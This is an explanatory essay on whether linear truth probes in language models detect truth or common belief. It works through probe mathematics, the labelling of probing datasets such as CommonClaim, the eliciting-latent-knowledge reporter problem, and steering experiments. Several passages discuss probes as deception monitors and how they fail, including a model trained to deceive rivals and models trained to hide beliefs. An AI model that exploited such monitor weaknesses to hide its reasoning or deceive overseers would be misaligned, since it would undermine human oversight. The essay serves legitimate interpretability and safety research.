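# Whether truth probes for language models detect truth or common belief

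## What a truth probe is and what else it might be reading

A truth probe is a small classifier that takes the numbers a language model computes internally while processing a statement and estimates whether the statement is true. Researchers build these probes because a model's answers are a poor guide to what it has learned. A model may output a falsehood because its training never supplied the right answer, or because its instructions or training favour the wrong one. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) describes the goal as a technique for determining whether a given model believes a given statement. Other researchers have since proposed using such probes to monitor for deception.

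People judge most statements in the standard tests correctly. "Tokyo is in Japan" is true, and nearly everyone would say so. A probe that tracked only common opinion would therefore do almost as well on these tests as one that tracked truth.

### From a sentence to a score

A language model splits text into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new list for every token from the lists it receives. The numbers a layer produces are called its activations. In the models discussed here, a token's activations depend on all the tokens before it, so the activations at the last token of a sentence can carry information about the whole sentence.

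Marks and Tegmark run statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan." through LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, and record the layer 15 activations at the final full stop. They chose that position because swapping in activations from a true statement around there changed whether the model output "TRUE" or "FALSE". The activations for each statement are a list of several thousand numbers, written h.

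A linear probe multiplies each of those numbers by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. It then squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

For example, if a statement's activation were only three numbers, h = (1.2, −0.5, 0.8), and the probe had weights w = (1.0, 0.4, 1.5) and b = 0, the total would be 1.2 − 0.2 + 1.2 = 2.2 and the score 0.90. If "The city of Baghdad is in China" gave h = (−0.6, 0.5, −1.2), the total would be −2.2 and the score 0.10. Researchers usually fit the weights to statements with known labels, though *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) finds them without labels, using contrast-consistent search. Either way, w defines a direction in the space of possible activations, and the probe measures how far along that direction a statement's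 activation lies. If true statements lie towards one end and false ones towards the other, researchers call it a truth direction.

Two numbers summarise how well a probe does. Accuracy is the share of statements that fall on the correct side of a cut-off, usually 0.5. AUC is the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one, so it needs no cut-off. Suppose three true statements score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three false ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Four of the six are on the correct side of 0.5, so the accuracy is 67%. The true statement scores higher in eight of the nine pairs of a true and a false statement, so the AUC is 0.89. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a value well below 0.5 means the probe tends to score false statements higher than true ones.

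A high score shows that a probe has found something in the model. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fitted four kinds of probe to statements about animals, using Llama-3.1-8B. All four separated the true statements from the false ones perfectly, with an AUC of 1.0. When they replaced the model's trained weights with random ones, the same probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58. The separation therefore came from training rather than from the probes, but a model could learn many properties that separate these particular sentences.

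### Four properties that usually go together

At least four properties could produce a high score.

- Truth: whether the statement is so.
- Common belief: what most people, or most human-written text, would say about it.
- Model belief: the model's own best estimate of whether it is so.
- Text likelihood: the probability the model assigns to that string of words.

On "Tokyo is in Japan" all four point the same way. Three other statements are enough to pull every pair of them apart.

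| Statement | Truth | Common belief | Model belief | Text likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The colour red makes bulls angry." | false | true | false, in a model that has learned the correction | high |
| "Charles III is king of the United Kingdom," given to a model whose training text ends in 2021 | true | true | false | low |
| "The city of Paris is not in France." | false | false | false | high |

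The bull statement separates common belief from both truth and model belief. Bulls actually react to the movement of the cape. The king statement separates model belief from truth, and the Paris statement separates text likelihood from truth, common belief and model belief.

Marks and Tegmark point out that after "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country. They found that the correlation between truth and text likelihood was 0.85 for plain statements about cities and 0.95 for Spanish–English translations, but −0.63 and −0.89 when the statements were negated. Negation therefore makes it fairly easy to separate truth from text likelihood. It doesn't separate truth from common belief, because it flips both: someone who thinks Paris is in France also thinks the negated sentence is false. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that because they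 use only simple, uncontroversial statements, they "cannot disambiguate truth from closely related features", and they list "commonly believed" first among those features. Bao and colleagues think probes likely capture an overlap between widely accepted beliefs and facts.

Model belief is the hardest of the four to define, partly because a model can play many characters. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the stance a model's default assistant character gives consistently when it has no incentive to lie, and checks it with five sampled answers per question. The paper then discards the questions on which that stance is wrong. This suits its aim of catching a model contradicting what it knows, but it means that truth and model belief are identical throughout its data.

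Their work also shows that the list of four is incomplete. They built three test sets, in each of which truth conflicts with another property. The properties are the likelihood of the answer, the private belief of a character the model is playing (such as Nora, who thinks that 7 × 6 = 13), and compliance with a formatting instruction. Each of the eight earlier probes they tried failed on at least one set. None of the three properties is common belief, though.

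### Why a model might represent either one

A language model learns to predict the next token of text written mostly by people. What people write depends on what they believe, so information about their beliefs improves prediction. An author who thinks red enrages bulls will finish a sentence about a matador to fit that belief, even if it is false. As Burns and colleagues note, a model that learns to imitate human text may learn to output common misconceptions. If nearly every writer shares an error, a model predicts their text better by reproducing the error than by correcting it.

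There is also a case for truth. Burns and colleagues say briefly that truth is a useful feature for many tasks, and Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, work out one way this could happen. False statements tend to cluster. In a collection of annotated news articles, two event mentions from the same article were both certainly false about twice as often as chance would give (0.0009 against 0.00044). A model that can tell early in a passage whether the passage is reliable can therefore predict the rest better. In their simplified setting, where a share ρ of passages is wholly true and the rest is random, the saving approaches

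H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits on a later fact, with a maximum of one bit at ρ = 0.5. They trained small transformers (the standard design for language models) on such data, and a linear truth direction did emerge.

In that experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues treat the answer that is frequent in the training data as the true one. Their mechanism explains why a model would track agreement with most of its training text, and it would work the same way if most of that text were wrong.

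*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) compares scattered errors with shared ones more directly. Krestnikov trained models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59.0% of the total probability it assigned to that solution and all the wrong ones the error generator could produce. Copying the frequencies in the data would give 50%. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, the correct solution had no advantage. Its share was between 43.5% and 48.8% at every model size, and Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50% to the length of the answers.

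A common misconception looks more like the consistent rule than like random error, since people who hold it all make the same mistake. The evidence from this comparison is only suggestive. Krestnikov measured outputs rather than activations, and his smaller models showed no preference for the truth even against random errors. One false rule, built differently, also lost to the correct answer (55.6%).

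A model could also represent both truth and common belief. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) describes a probe for statements that people of a past era believed. Its direction is nearly perpendicular to that of a truth probe, which the paper takes as a sign that it reads a property distinct from truth. This is some evidence that models can represent the two separately, although the paper also warns that its truth probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

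### The direct translator and the human simulator

The worry is older than most truth probes and goes back to *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center. The report describes an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what a security camera will show after any sequence of actions. Some sequences end with the diamond gone and the camera tampered with, so that people watching the video still see the diamond on its pedestal. The predictor can forecast that video correctly only if its internal computation somehow reflects the tampering.

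The obvious remedy is to add a reporter, a component that takes the predictor's internal computation as input and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" The developers train it on situations simple enough for human judges to be confident of the answers, and hope that it stays honest on harder ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce:

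- The direct translator takes the predictor's own picture of the situation and puts it into human terms.
- The human simulator takes the actions and the video, works out what a human would conclude from them, and gives that as the answer.

A truthful reporter and a human simulator give the same answer wherever the human judge is right. If the judge is right on every training example, both fit the training data equally well. If the judge ever makes a mistake, the human simulator fits better, because it copies the mistake. The two give different answers on questions that people cannot check for themselves, which are the ones people would want a reporter for. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) still locates the difficulty in questions about variables hidden from the person asking.

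A truth probe is a very small reporter, with two qualifications. First, a linear probe only adds up weighted numbers, so it can't simulate human reasoning by itself. It can act as a human simulator only if the model has already computed something like "what people would say", which is why the argument about predicting human text matters. Second, even a perfect direct translator would report the model's beliefs, including the mistaken ones, rather than the truth.

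*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates the same ambiguity in a simple setting. A model is supposed to report a secret bit (0 or 1) correctly to an ally and give the opposite answer to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so fitting a probe to one is identical to fitting it to the other, which Jayabahu calls "perfect aliasing". For a model that had learned to deceive every rival, the probe fitted to ally conversations had an AUC of 0.006 on rival conversations, meaning it ranked the bits almost perfectly backwards. A probe fitted to both kinds of conversation scored 1.000, though it also had about twice as many examples. The prompt stated the bit outright, so the result does not carry over directly to factual knowledge, and the alternative to truth here is a prescribed answer, not a common belief. But the same ambiguity arises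 whenever two labels agree on all the data used to fit a probe.

### How few statements decide the matter

In practice truth and common belief do not agree on all the data, only on nearly all of it. Suppose they differ on a share d of the statements in a test. A perfect belief-reader, meaning a probe that gives the common belief every time, is wrong on exactly those statements, so its accuracy is 1 − d. (Its AUC is also 1 − d if the disagreements are equally frequent among true and false statements.)

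Suppose a dataset has 1,500 statements, about as many as each of two sets that Marks and Tegmark built, and truth and common belief differ on 1% of them (d = 1%). A probe that reads common belief would then get 15 statements wrong and the other 1,485 right, scoring 99%. If the researcher fits the probe on 80% of the statements and tests it on the rest, only about three of those 15 will be in the test set.

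If another 15 statements, or 1%, are mislabeled at random, a perfect truth-reader also scores about 99%, since it contradicts every wrong label. A score of 99% could therefore come from a perfect truth-reader tested on slightly faulty labels or a perfect belief-reader tested on correct ones.

Errors that follow common belief are worse. Let q be the share of tie-breaking statements that carry the believed label instead of the true one. On all other statements the two probes give the same answer and gain or lose together, so the truth-reader's lead in accuracy is

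d(1 − 2q).

The truth-reader's lead disappears at q = ½. With 15 tie-breaking statements, eight wrong labels, about 0.5% of the whole set, put the belief-reader ahead. If all 15 labels are wrong, the belief-reader scores 100% and the truth-reader 99%. The human judge in the diamond example makes the same mistake, and it is a natural one because whoever writes the labels may also hold the common belief.

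Collecting more statements of the same kind reduces the sampling noise but does not change d. On a test made up only of correctly labeled tie-breaking statements, d is 1 because the truth-reader gets every statement right and the belief-reader gets every one wrong.

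## Where the labels in the probing datasets come from

How well a test can separate truth from common belief depends on which statements it includes and who labeled them. The main probing datasets come without measurements of how many of their statements people get wrong, but the descriptions of how they were built are enough for a rough estimate. Their labels overlap with common belief in three ways.

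- **Facts everyone knows.** Nearly every adult would say that seventy-four is larger than sixty-one, so truth and popular opinion give the same answer.
- **Facts few people hold a view on.** Most people couldn't say which country Oranjestad is in. There is no popular opinion for a probe to read, although plenty of written text gives the answer.
- **Labels that are human judgements.** Whether a film review is positive depends on what its writer meant and how readers take it. No further fact could prove all of them wrong.

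### Statements built from reference tables

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, wanted statements that were clearly true or false, on several unrelated topics, about things that would have appeared in a language model's training text. They found no suitable dataset, so they wrote 6,084 sentences on six topics. For five topics they started from a reference table: a database of cities, Wikipedia's list of inventors, PubChem's periodic table, National Geographic Kids for animals and a Forbes list of large companies. They made each true sentence by taking a property from the correct row ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1") and each false one by taking the same property from another row chosen at random ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34").

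Taking the false value from a random row keeps most misconceptions out of the dataset, because a random value will rarely match a mistake that many people share. In one false sentence, the whale has a long snout for eating termites, which nobody believes. Azaria and Mitchell explain the idea behind their method with "The sun orbits the Earth", a falsehood that people once accepted, but their way of generating false sentences would hardly ever produce one like it.

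The set can still label a misconception as true if the reference table repeats it. This is most likely for inventions, because popular histories often credit one person with the work of a group. For example, the set labels "Grace Hopper invented the COBOL programming language" as true. But a committee designed COBOL, drawing heavily on an earlier language of Hopper's, so the label arguably follows the popular story.

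Azaria and Mitchell created the sixth topic, scientific facts, differently. They asked ChatGPT for facts that are "well known to humans" and then for the opposite of each. Two annotators checked the results, and Azaria and Mitchell removed the 48 facts whose classification either annotator questioned, leaving 612 sentences. The request limited the facts to widely accepted ones, and the check could catch a misconception only if at least one annotator knew it was false.

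Marks and Tegmark built their own sets, which they call curated, from similar material. They took cities from the GeoNames database, kept those with more than 500,000 inhabitants in widely recognised countries, and wrote one true and one false sentence for each. They drew the false country at random, in proportion to how often each country appears in the true sentences. Even if many people wrongly believed that a certain city was in Germany, the chance that its false sentence named Germany would depend only on how often Germany appears in the true sentences.

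The cities dataset includes both well-known and obscure cities. Most people know where Tokyo is, but few people outside China could place most Chinese cities of half a million. A few cities are in disputed territory. Marks and Tegmark give "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine" as an example of a true statement. Most governments consider Sevastopol part of Ukraine, but Russia has controlled the city since 2014 and claims it, so popular opinion varies by country.

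The labels for the number comparisons follow from arithmetic, so people can't reasonably disagree about them. The sentences cover every ordered pair of different numbers from fifty-one to ninety-nine, excluding multiples of ten, which gives 45 × 44 = 1,980 sentences with "larger" and 1,980 with "smaller".

The 354 translations ("The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'") are partly human judgements, because a word means what its speakers use it to mean. If all Spanish speakers began using "silla" for a table, it would mean "table", so they could not all be wrong about it. English speakers who know no Spanish could still share a mistake, for instance about a word that resembles an English one. However, Marks and Tegmark paired the false translations at random, and Marks, who speaks Spanish, deleted the ambiguous words by hand.

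Marks and Tegmark also tested their probes on three datasets adapted from other researchers, which they call uncurated. The first is the company sentences from Azaria and Mitchell, and the second is Counterfact, which has 31,960 sentences such as "The official religion of Malacca sultanate is Christianity". Counterfact's false sentences use a plausible alternative of the same type rather than a random one, so they are closer to mistakes people might make, although few people have any opinion about the religion of the Malacca sultanate. The third dataset, CommonClaim, has a much more serious problem.

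### Why obscure facts only half solve the problem

Obscure facts weaken one version of the confound, in which a probe measures how many people accept a statement. Suppose 1,000 adults were asked whether Oranjestad is in Aruba, and 980 said they didn't know. Popular opinion would then provide almost no signal for such a probe to detect. If a probe still separates true sentences about such places from false ones, it is probably not measuring popular opinion.

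A truth probe could still be detecting what people have written. A language model learns where Oranjestad is from text written by the few people who know or have looked it up. Suppose 500 sentences in the training text place the city in Aruba and two place it elsewhere. Most of the text then gives the true answer, and the text is much less divided than popular opinion. The dataset's label can't show whether the probe detects truth or agreement with the text, because the label comes from a reference table that people also wrote. If an error had spread from one atlas to most of the others, the table and the training text would probably both contain it.

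Azaria and Mitchell required every statement to rest on information in the model's training data. This is reasonable for their purpose, because a model cannot learn a city's location if no training text mentions it. It also means that a label contradicting the training text would count as a flaw in the dataset.

Ravfogel and colleagues found a training pattern that fits this account. Their small models first memorised individual associations, within a few training steps, and only much later learned to separate true statements from false ones along a line. In that setting, the separation depends on associations the model has already learned from its training text, which are all it has for an obscure city.

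In an appendix, Marks and Tegmark separately list "widely believed" and "believed by educated people" as properties that a probe might detect instead of truth. Using obscure facts helps distinguish truth from what is widely believed, but hardly at all from what educated people believe.

### Tasks in which the label is a judgement

To score their label-free method, Burns and colleagues used ten tasks that people had already labelled. They took 1,000 examples from each (500 from the smallest) and turned every example into a question with two possible answers.

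In eight of the ten, the question concerns a piece of text:

- Two ask whether a review is positive or negative (IMDB and Amazon). The labels come from the star ratings that the reviewers gave.
- Two ask for the topic of a text (AG-News and DBpedia-14).
- Two ask how one piece of text bears on another. RTE asks whether one passage implies another, and QNLI asks whether a sentence answers a question.
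- Two ask which continuation of a short story or event makes more sense (COPA and Story-Cloze).

Human judgement determines whether "The sentiment of this review is positive" is correct. Common belief and truth are therefore the same thing here, so d is zero by definition, and a probe that detects whether people would call the review positive is also detecting the truth. Topics and story endings work in much the same way, because the right answer is the category an editor would choose or the ending a reader would find sensible. Entailment is closer to a matter of logic, but RTE's labels still record what readers thought followed from a passage.

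The other two tasks are about the world. In PIQA, the model chooses which of two ways of doing an everyday physical task would work. BoolQ consists of yes-no questions that people typed into a search engine. Some of these questions must involve misconceptions, because people often search for things they are unsure about. But the BoolQ annotators answered from a Wikipedia passage rather than from memory, so their labels avoid many popular mistakes while still staying close to human-written text.

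One of the six models that Burns and colleagues tested was T0, whose developers had trained it on nine of the ten tasks, including some of the examples used for testing. T0's activations may therefore carry information about the answer an annotator would give, because it was trained to produce that answer. Burns and colleagues left T0 out of their averages because the comparison would have been unfair.

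### CommonClaim

Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, built CommonClaim to help them find prompts that would make a version of GPT-3 produce obvious falsehoods. To see what the model tended to write, they gave it openings such as "A weird fact:" and "A counterintuitive fact:" and filtered out text that didn't resemble a factual claim. They kept 20,000 sentences, and two paid workers labelled each one.

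The instructions told the workers to mark a sentence true if "a typical adult would find this to be accurate", and false if a typical adult would find it inaccurate, misleading, untruthful or "BS". The third label, "neither", covered opinions, vague statements, statements without context and facts that are not common knowledge, such as the instructions' example that the bumblebee bat is the world's smallest mammal.

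Casper and colleagues used the same standard to select the workers. Candidates had to give the expected answer to all six test questions. One question was whether Texas has the most diverse bird life of any US state. The expected answer was "neither", so a candidate who looked it up and correctly marked the claim true or false would have failed.

The labels therefore estimate common belief. Casper and colleagues note that "common knowledge-true" is not the same as true, and that some false sentences received the true label because they are common misconceptions. Their example is "Camels store water in twin bags called humps", although the humps store fat. The sentence "The blue whale is the largest animal to have ever lived on Earth" received the label "neither" because too few people know it.

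The estimate is also noisy. The two workers agreed on 60.5% of the sentences. On 27.7% only one of them chose "neither", and on 11.7% one chose true and the other false. Workers were also instructed to use their own judgement and to mark a sentence false if it sounded absurd, which may explain some of the disagreement. A worker who knew about camels might well have marked that sentence false, whatever a typical adult would think. Casper and colleagues also asked ChatGPT whether each sentence was commonly known to be true or false, and its answer matched the human label only 54% of the time.

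Marks and Tegmark turned CommonClaim into a true/false test. They kept the sentences that both workers had marked true or both had marked false, then removed true ones until there were equal numbers of each, leaving 4,450 sentences. They describe the original labels as true, false or neither, without mentioning the typical adult. But they warn that some statements are ambiguous or of unclear truth value, such as "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable", which is labelled true.

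Requiring agreement is a sensible way to remove careless labels, but it makes the confusion with common belief worse in two ways. First, it removes nearly all the obscure facts, since the workers had been told to mark those "neither". As the Oranjestad example shows, obscure facts are the ones that can help to rule out popular opinion. Second, it favours misconceptions that carry the wrong label. Suppose that for a typical misconception 70% of workers give the believed label and 30% give the true one, and ignore "neither". Two independent workers will both give the believed label 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time and both give the true one 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. The filter discards the remaining 42%. Among the misconceptions that survive, the share with the believed label is

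q = 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 0.84.

The previous section gave a truth-reader's lead over a belief-reader as d(1 − 2q). This lead is −0.4d before the filter, where q = 0.7, and about −0.69d after it, so a probe that reads common belief would score higher on this test than one that reads truth. The gap would be small if d is small, and nobody has measured d for CommonClaim. But d is probably larger there than in the sets built from tables, because a model asked for weird or counterintuitive facts is likely to repeat popular myths.

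The damage to Marks and Tegmark's own results is limited because CommonClaim was one of many test sets, and they did not fit their main probes to it.

*Truth is Universal* (2024) reuses Marks and Tegmark's version of CommonClaim as a true/false set, although it states that the labels follow "human common knowledge". In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), Laurito, Maiya and colleagues call them "ground truth labels" and describe CommonClaim as full of questions designed to trick a model with common misconceptions. That description doesn't match the account from Casper and colleagues, who say GPT-3 wrote the statements on request. It fits TruthfulQA much better, a set of questions aimed at popular misconceptions that Laurito and colleagues also use.

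The mix-up matters for one of their experiments, in which they add a prompt about a professor who answers "without falling prey to any common myths" and then check the probes against the labels. If those labels came from CommonClaim, some common myths counted as correct answers.

### What newer datasets changed

Several newer datasets vary the form of the sentences. *Truth is Universal* joins pairs of existing statements with "and" or "or", in sets of 500. *Prompt-Guided Internal States for Hallucination Detection of Large Language Models* (2024) uses LogicStruct, which puts six topics into different grammatical structures. Such datasets help catch probes that depend on the wording, but they do little to separate truth from common belief, because anyone who is right about both parts of an "and" sentence will be right about the whole.

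*Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) adds sentences that Llama 2-7B and OPT-6.7B generated from trivia questions. These sentences are closer to what a model writes in use, but the paper's labels are also only true or false.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) built three sets of statements for *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, with 22,655 statements in total. The sets cover the locations of cities (from GeoNames), the uses of medicines (from the DrugBank database) and the meanings of words (from an online dictionary). Each set has true statements, false statements and statements labelled "neither", which use invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate".

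To invent names, they split real names into short overlapping groups of letters, counted how often each group followed another, and used those frequencies to generate new names that look real. They then checked whether each invented city name matched a real place in GeoNames.

This "neither" differs from the one in CommonClaim, which Casper and colleagues used for true facts that few people know. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad count such facts as true ("The city of Mâcon is located in France") and reserve "neither" for statements on which the model should have no information. Their city set includes places with as few as 30,000 inhabitants.

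Together, these choices make the datasets a good test of whether a probe tracks popular opinion. Most people have no view on whether Mâcon is in France, Dharān is in Ecuador or Staakess is in Marbate, so a probe that tracked popular opinion would treat the three statements alike. But the datasets label them true, false and neither, respectively.

The test does not distinguish truth from what people have written. People have written that Mâcon is in France and that Dharān is in another country, and nobody has written anything about Staakess. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad define the three classes by the knowledge a model acquired from its training text. They call a statement true for a model if that knowledge gives it enough support, false if that knowledge supports the opposite, and neither if it supports neither side.

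They criticise earlier work for treating human labels as a record of what a model knows. They argue that a label can be correct even if the model never encountered the fact it describes, so a probe fitted to it may pick up the labeller's choices instead of the model's knowledge. But their concern is the gap between truth and model belief, and they don't address common belief.

For its test collection, *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) uses 13 models trained to hide a belief and checks from their written reasoning that they hold it. For another, von Klinski and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists, and had people review the responses. Von Klinski and colleagues call for training data in which truth is no longer correlated with other concepts.

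The table lists the main datasets. The last column is an estimate based on how each dataset was built, because none of these papers polled people on the statements.

| Dataset | Statements | Source of the labels | Share on which truth and common belief could differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azaria and Mitchell, five topics | 5,472 on cities, inventions, elements, animals and companies | Reference tables, with random rows for false versions | Under 1%; perhaps a few per cent for inventions |
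| Azaria and Mitchell, scientific facts | 612 well-known facts and their opposites | ChatGPT, checked by two people | About 1% or less |
| Marks and Tegmark, cities and translations | Large cities, common Spanish words | GeoNames; a word list checked by a Spanish speaker | Under 1% |
| Marks and Tegmark, number comparisons | 3,960 | Arithmetic | None |
| Counterfact, as adapted by Marks and Tegmark | 31,960 facts, many of them obscure | An existing dataset, with plausible false versions | Perhaps 1% |
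| Burns and colleagues, eight tasks | Reviews, topics, entailment, story endings | Judgements by writers, editors and readers | None, because the judgement is the answer |
| Burns and colleagues, BoolQ and PIQA | Questions about the world | Annotators | Perhaps a few per cent |
| CommonClaim, as adapted by Marks and Tegmark | 4,450 sentences by GPT-3 | Two workers' view of what a typical adult would think | Unknown, probably the largest here; most such labels follow belief |
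| Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad | 16,403 true or false, 6,252 neither | Reference databases; invented names | Under 1% |

None of these sets records both whether a statement is true and how widely people believe it. CommonClaim comes closest to recording belief, with two people's estimates for each sentence, but has no separate label for truth. The others label only truth. Casper and colleagues suggested further work comparing common knowledge with objective fact. One way to do this would be to fact-check their 20,000 sentences. Such a comparison needs statements on which truth and common belief differ, and the camel sentence shows that the set contains at least some.

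## How a labelled probe is fitted, and what its transfer tests rule out

Apart from CommonClaim, these datasets contain very few statements on which truth and common belief differ. The labels therefore do little to determine whether a fitted probe tracks truth or common belief. This depends mostly on how the model represents the two and how the researcher calculates the probe's weights.

### Two ways to calculate the weights

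Marks and Tegmark first subtract the average activation from every activation in a dataset. Their probes then need no added constant, and the score is simply p = σ(w · h). Logistic regression, the usual method, looks for the weights w that make this quantity as small as possible over N training statements:

−(1/N) Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ],

where y is 1 for a statement labelled true and 0 for one labelled false. A true statement adds 0.11 to the sum if its score is 0.9, and 2.3 if its score is 0.1. The simplest way to find good weights is to start from zero and improve them in small steps. At each step, every statement contributes a multiple of (y − p)h to the change in w. A true statement that scores too low moves the weights towards its own activation, and a false one that scores too high moves them away.

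The alternative is the difference-of-means or "mass-mean" probe, which requires no search:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, p = σ(θ · h).

Here μ⁺ is the average activation of the true statements and μ⁻ is the average for the false ones. If the test and training statements come from the same dataset, Marks and Tegmark use a corrected version, p = σ(θ · Σ⁻¹h). The matrix Σ measures how much activations vary among statements with the same label, and multiplying by its inverse reduces the weight of directions in which they vary a lot.

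The two methods can give different directions. Suppose a true statement adds (1, 0) to an activation and a false one subtracts it, while sentence length adds or subtracts (1, 1) independently of truth. Logistic regression moves towards (1, −1), which cancels the effect of length. The mass-mean method gives (2, 0), which is a worse classifier on these data but points along the direction the model uses for truth. Marks and Tegmark prefer the mass-mean method for this reason. They also prove that if true and false activations follow bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions with the same spread, logistic regression with unlimited data finds the direction of the corrected mass-mean probe, Σ⁻¹θ.

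### When truth and belief always agree in training

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers:

h = T·t + B·b.

T is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. B is +1 if most people believe the statement and −1 if most people reject it. The vectors t and b are the model's representations of truth and common belief. Let t = (1, 0) and b = (0, 2), so common belief affects the activation twice as strongly as truth does.

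If T = B for every training statement, the true statements have the activation (1, 2) and the false ones have (−1, −2), so the mean difference is (2, 4). A believed falsehood has T = −1 and B = +1, so its activation is (−1, 2) and the probe's total is 2 × (−1) + 4 × 2 = +6. This total converts to a score of 0.998, so the probe classifies the falsehood as true. The table shows how the result changes with a weaker representation of belief or with different training statements.

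| Training statements | b | Mean difference | Total for a believed falsehood | Classified as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = B throughout | (0, 2) | (2, 4) | −2 + 8 = +6 | true |
| T = B throughout | (0, 0.5) | (2, 1) | −2 + 0.5 = −1.5 | false |
| All four combinations of T and B, equally common | (0, 2) | (2, 0) | −2 + 0 = −2 | false |

When T = B for every training statement, the total for a believed falsehood is 2(|b|² − |t|²), where |b| and |t| are the lengths of the two vectors. The probe therefore gets believed falsehoods wrong whenever the model represents common belief more strongly than truth. Its accuracy on the training statements is 100% in every row of the table.

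Logistic regression makes the same mistake in this example. Every activation is a multiple of t + b, and the weights are built up from activations, so the weights also point along t + b = (1, 2). Real activations are noisier, which can change the outcome. Suppose other details of the sentences add random variation with a standard deviation of 1 to the first number and 4 to the second. By Marks and Tegmark's theorem, logistic regression then uses weights in the proportion 1/1² to 2/4², or (1, 0.125). A believed falsehood now scores −1 + 0.25 = −0.75 and is classified as false, while the uncorrected mass-mean probe still gives it +6.

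A few training statements on which truth and common belief differ barely affect the mass-mean probe. If such statements make up a share d of both the true and the false statements, the mean difference is 2t + 2(1 − 2d)b. At d = 1%, the total for a believed falsehood falls from 6 to 5.84, and it becomes negative only when d exceeds 37.5%.

Logistic regression reacts more strongly, since each statement it gets wrong keeps changing the weights. In the two-number example, a handful of correctly labelled tie-breaking statements would eventually be enough. But an activation in LLaMA-3-8B has 4,096 numbers, so a linear probe trained on 1,500 statements can generally fit any set of labels by using incidental details of each sentence. It could therefore classify 15 tie-breaking statements correctly in training and still get a new one wrong.

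### Transfer to new topics and negated sentences

In 2023 Marks and Tegmark tested whether probes fitted to one kind of sentence work on others. They used three LLaMA-2 models and fitted each probe to a narrow set of sentences, such as statements about cities or number comparisons. In the two larger models, every type of probe fitted to both "larger" and "smaller" number comparisons correctly classified more than 95% of the sentences about Spanish translations.

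The comparisons and translations share no topic and hardly any wording, so a probe that relied on the form of its training sentences could not have produced this result. A probe that tracked text likelihood might have, because likelihood and truth are closely correlated in the translations. A probe that tracked common belief would also have produced it. T = B in both sets, so the direction (2, 4) classifies both perfectly.

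Negated sentences are a better test, because a probe that tracked text likelihood would mostly score the false ones above the true ones. When Marks and Tegmark added negated city sentences to the plain ones in training, average accuracy on the other datasets rose, mainly because the probes did better on negated translations. Good results on negated sentences rule out text likelihood as the whole explanation. They don't rule out common belief, because negating a commonly believed truth produces a sentence that is both false and commonly disbelieved.

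Sentence form matters more in smaller models. Marks and Tegmark plotted the activations along the directions in which they varied most. In LLaMA-2-13B, the direction from false to true for "larger" sentences was opposite to the one for "smaller" sentences. In LLaMA-2-70B, it was the same for both.

A similar change occurs across the layers of LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, the direction from false to true city sentences is opposite for plain and negated sentences. The two directions are at right angles around layer 12 and line up in later layers. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the early layers represent close association, such as between Beijing and China, and that something more like truth becomes prominent later.

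### Text that is likely but not factual

Marks and Tegmark also built a probe for likelihood. They had LLaMA-13B generate 10,000 passages of up to 100 tokens, each ending with either the model's most likely next token or its 100th most likely. The content was unrestricted and included text such as the blurb of a market report and a programming question, so the two classes differed in likelihood rather than factual accuracy.

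Probes fitted to these passages did well on the plain translations but worse than guessing on datasets where likely sentences tend to be false. The models therefore represent some information relevant to truth beyond how plausible the text is. But the experiment doesn't show that the truth probes ignore likelihood, and it doesn't test whether they detect common belief.

### Changing the activations

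A probe's accuracy cannot show whether the model uses the direction the probe found, because a model may contain information that it never uses. Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, prove a general version of this for networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input. Such a network can treat two groups of inputs differently only if their activations are linearly separable at some layer, but this separation isn't enough, because a later layer can merge the groups again.

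To test that, Marks and Tegmark gave the models two labelled translations and a third followed by "This statement is:". They then added the probe's direction to the activations over the end of the third statement, scaling it so that it would turn the average false statement into the average true one. For true statements they subtracted it. They measured D, the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE", and calculated the effect on false statements as

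(D after the change − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements).

A value of 0 means the change had no effect, and a value of 1 means it made the model label false statements "TRUE" as confidently as true ones. The table gives this effect and the corresponding one for true statements.

| Training data and method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
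|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and negated cities, logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
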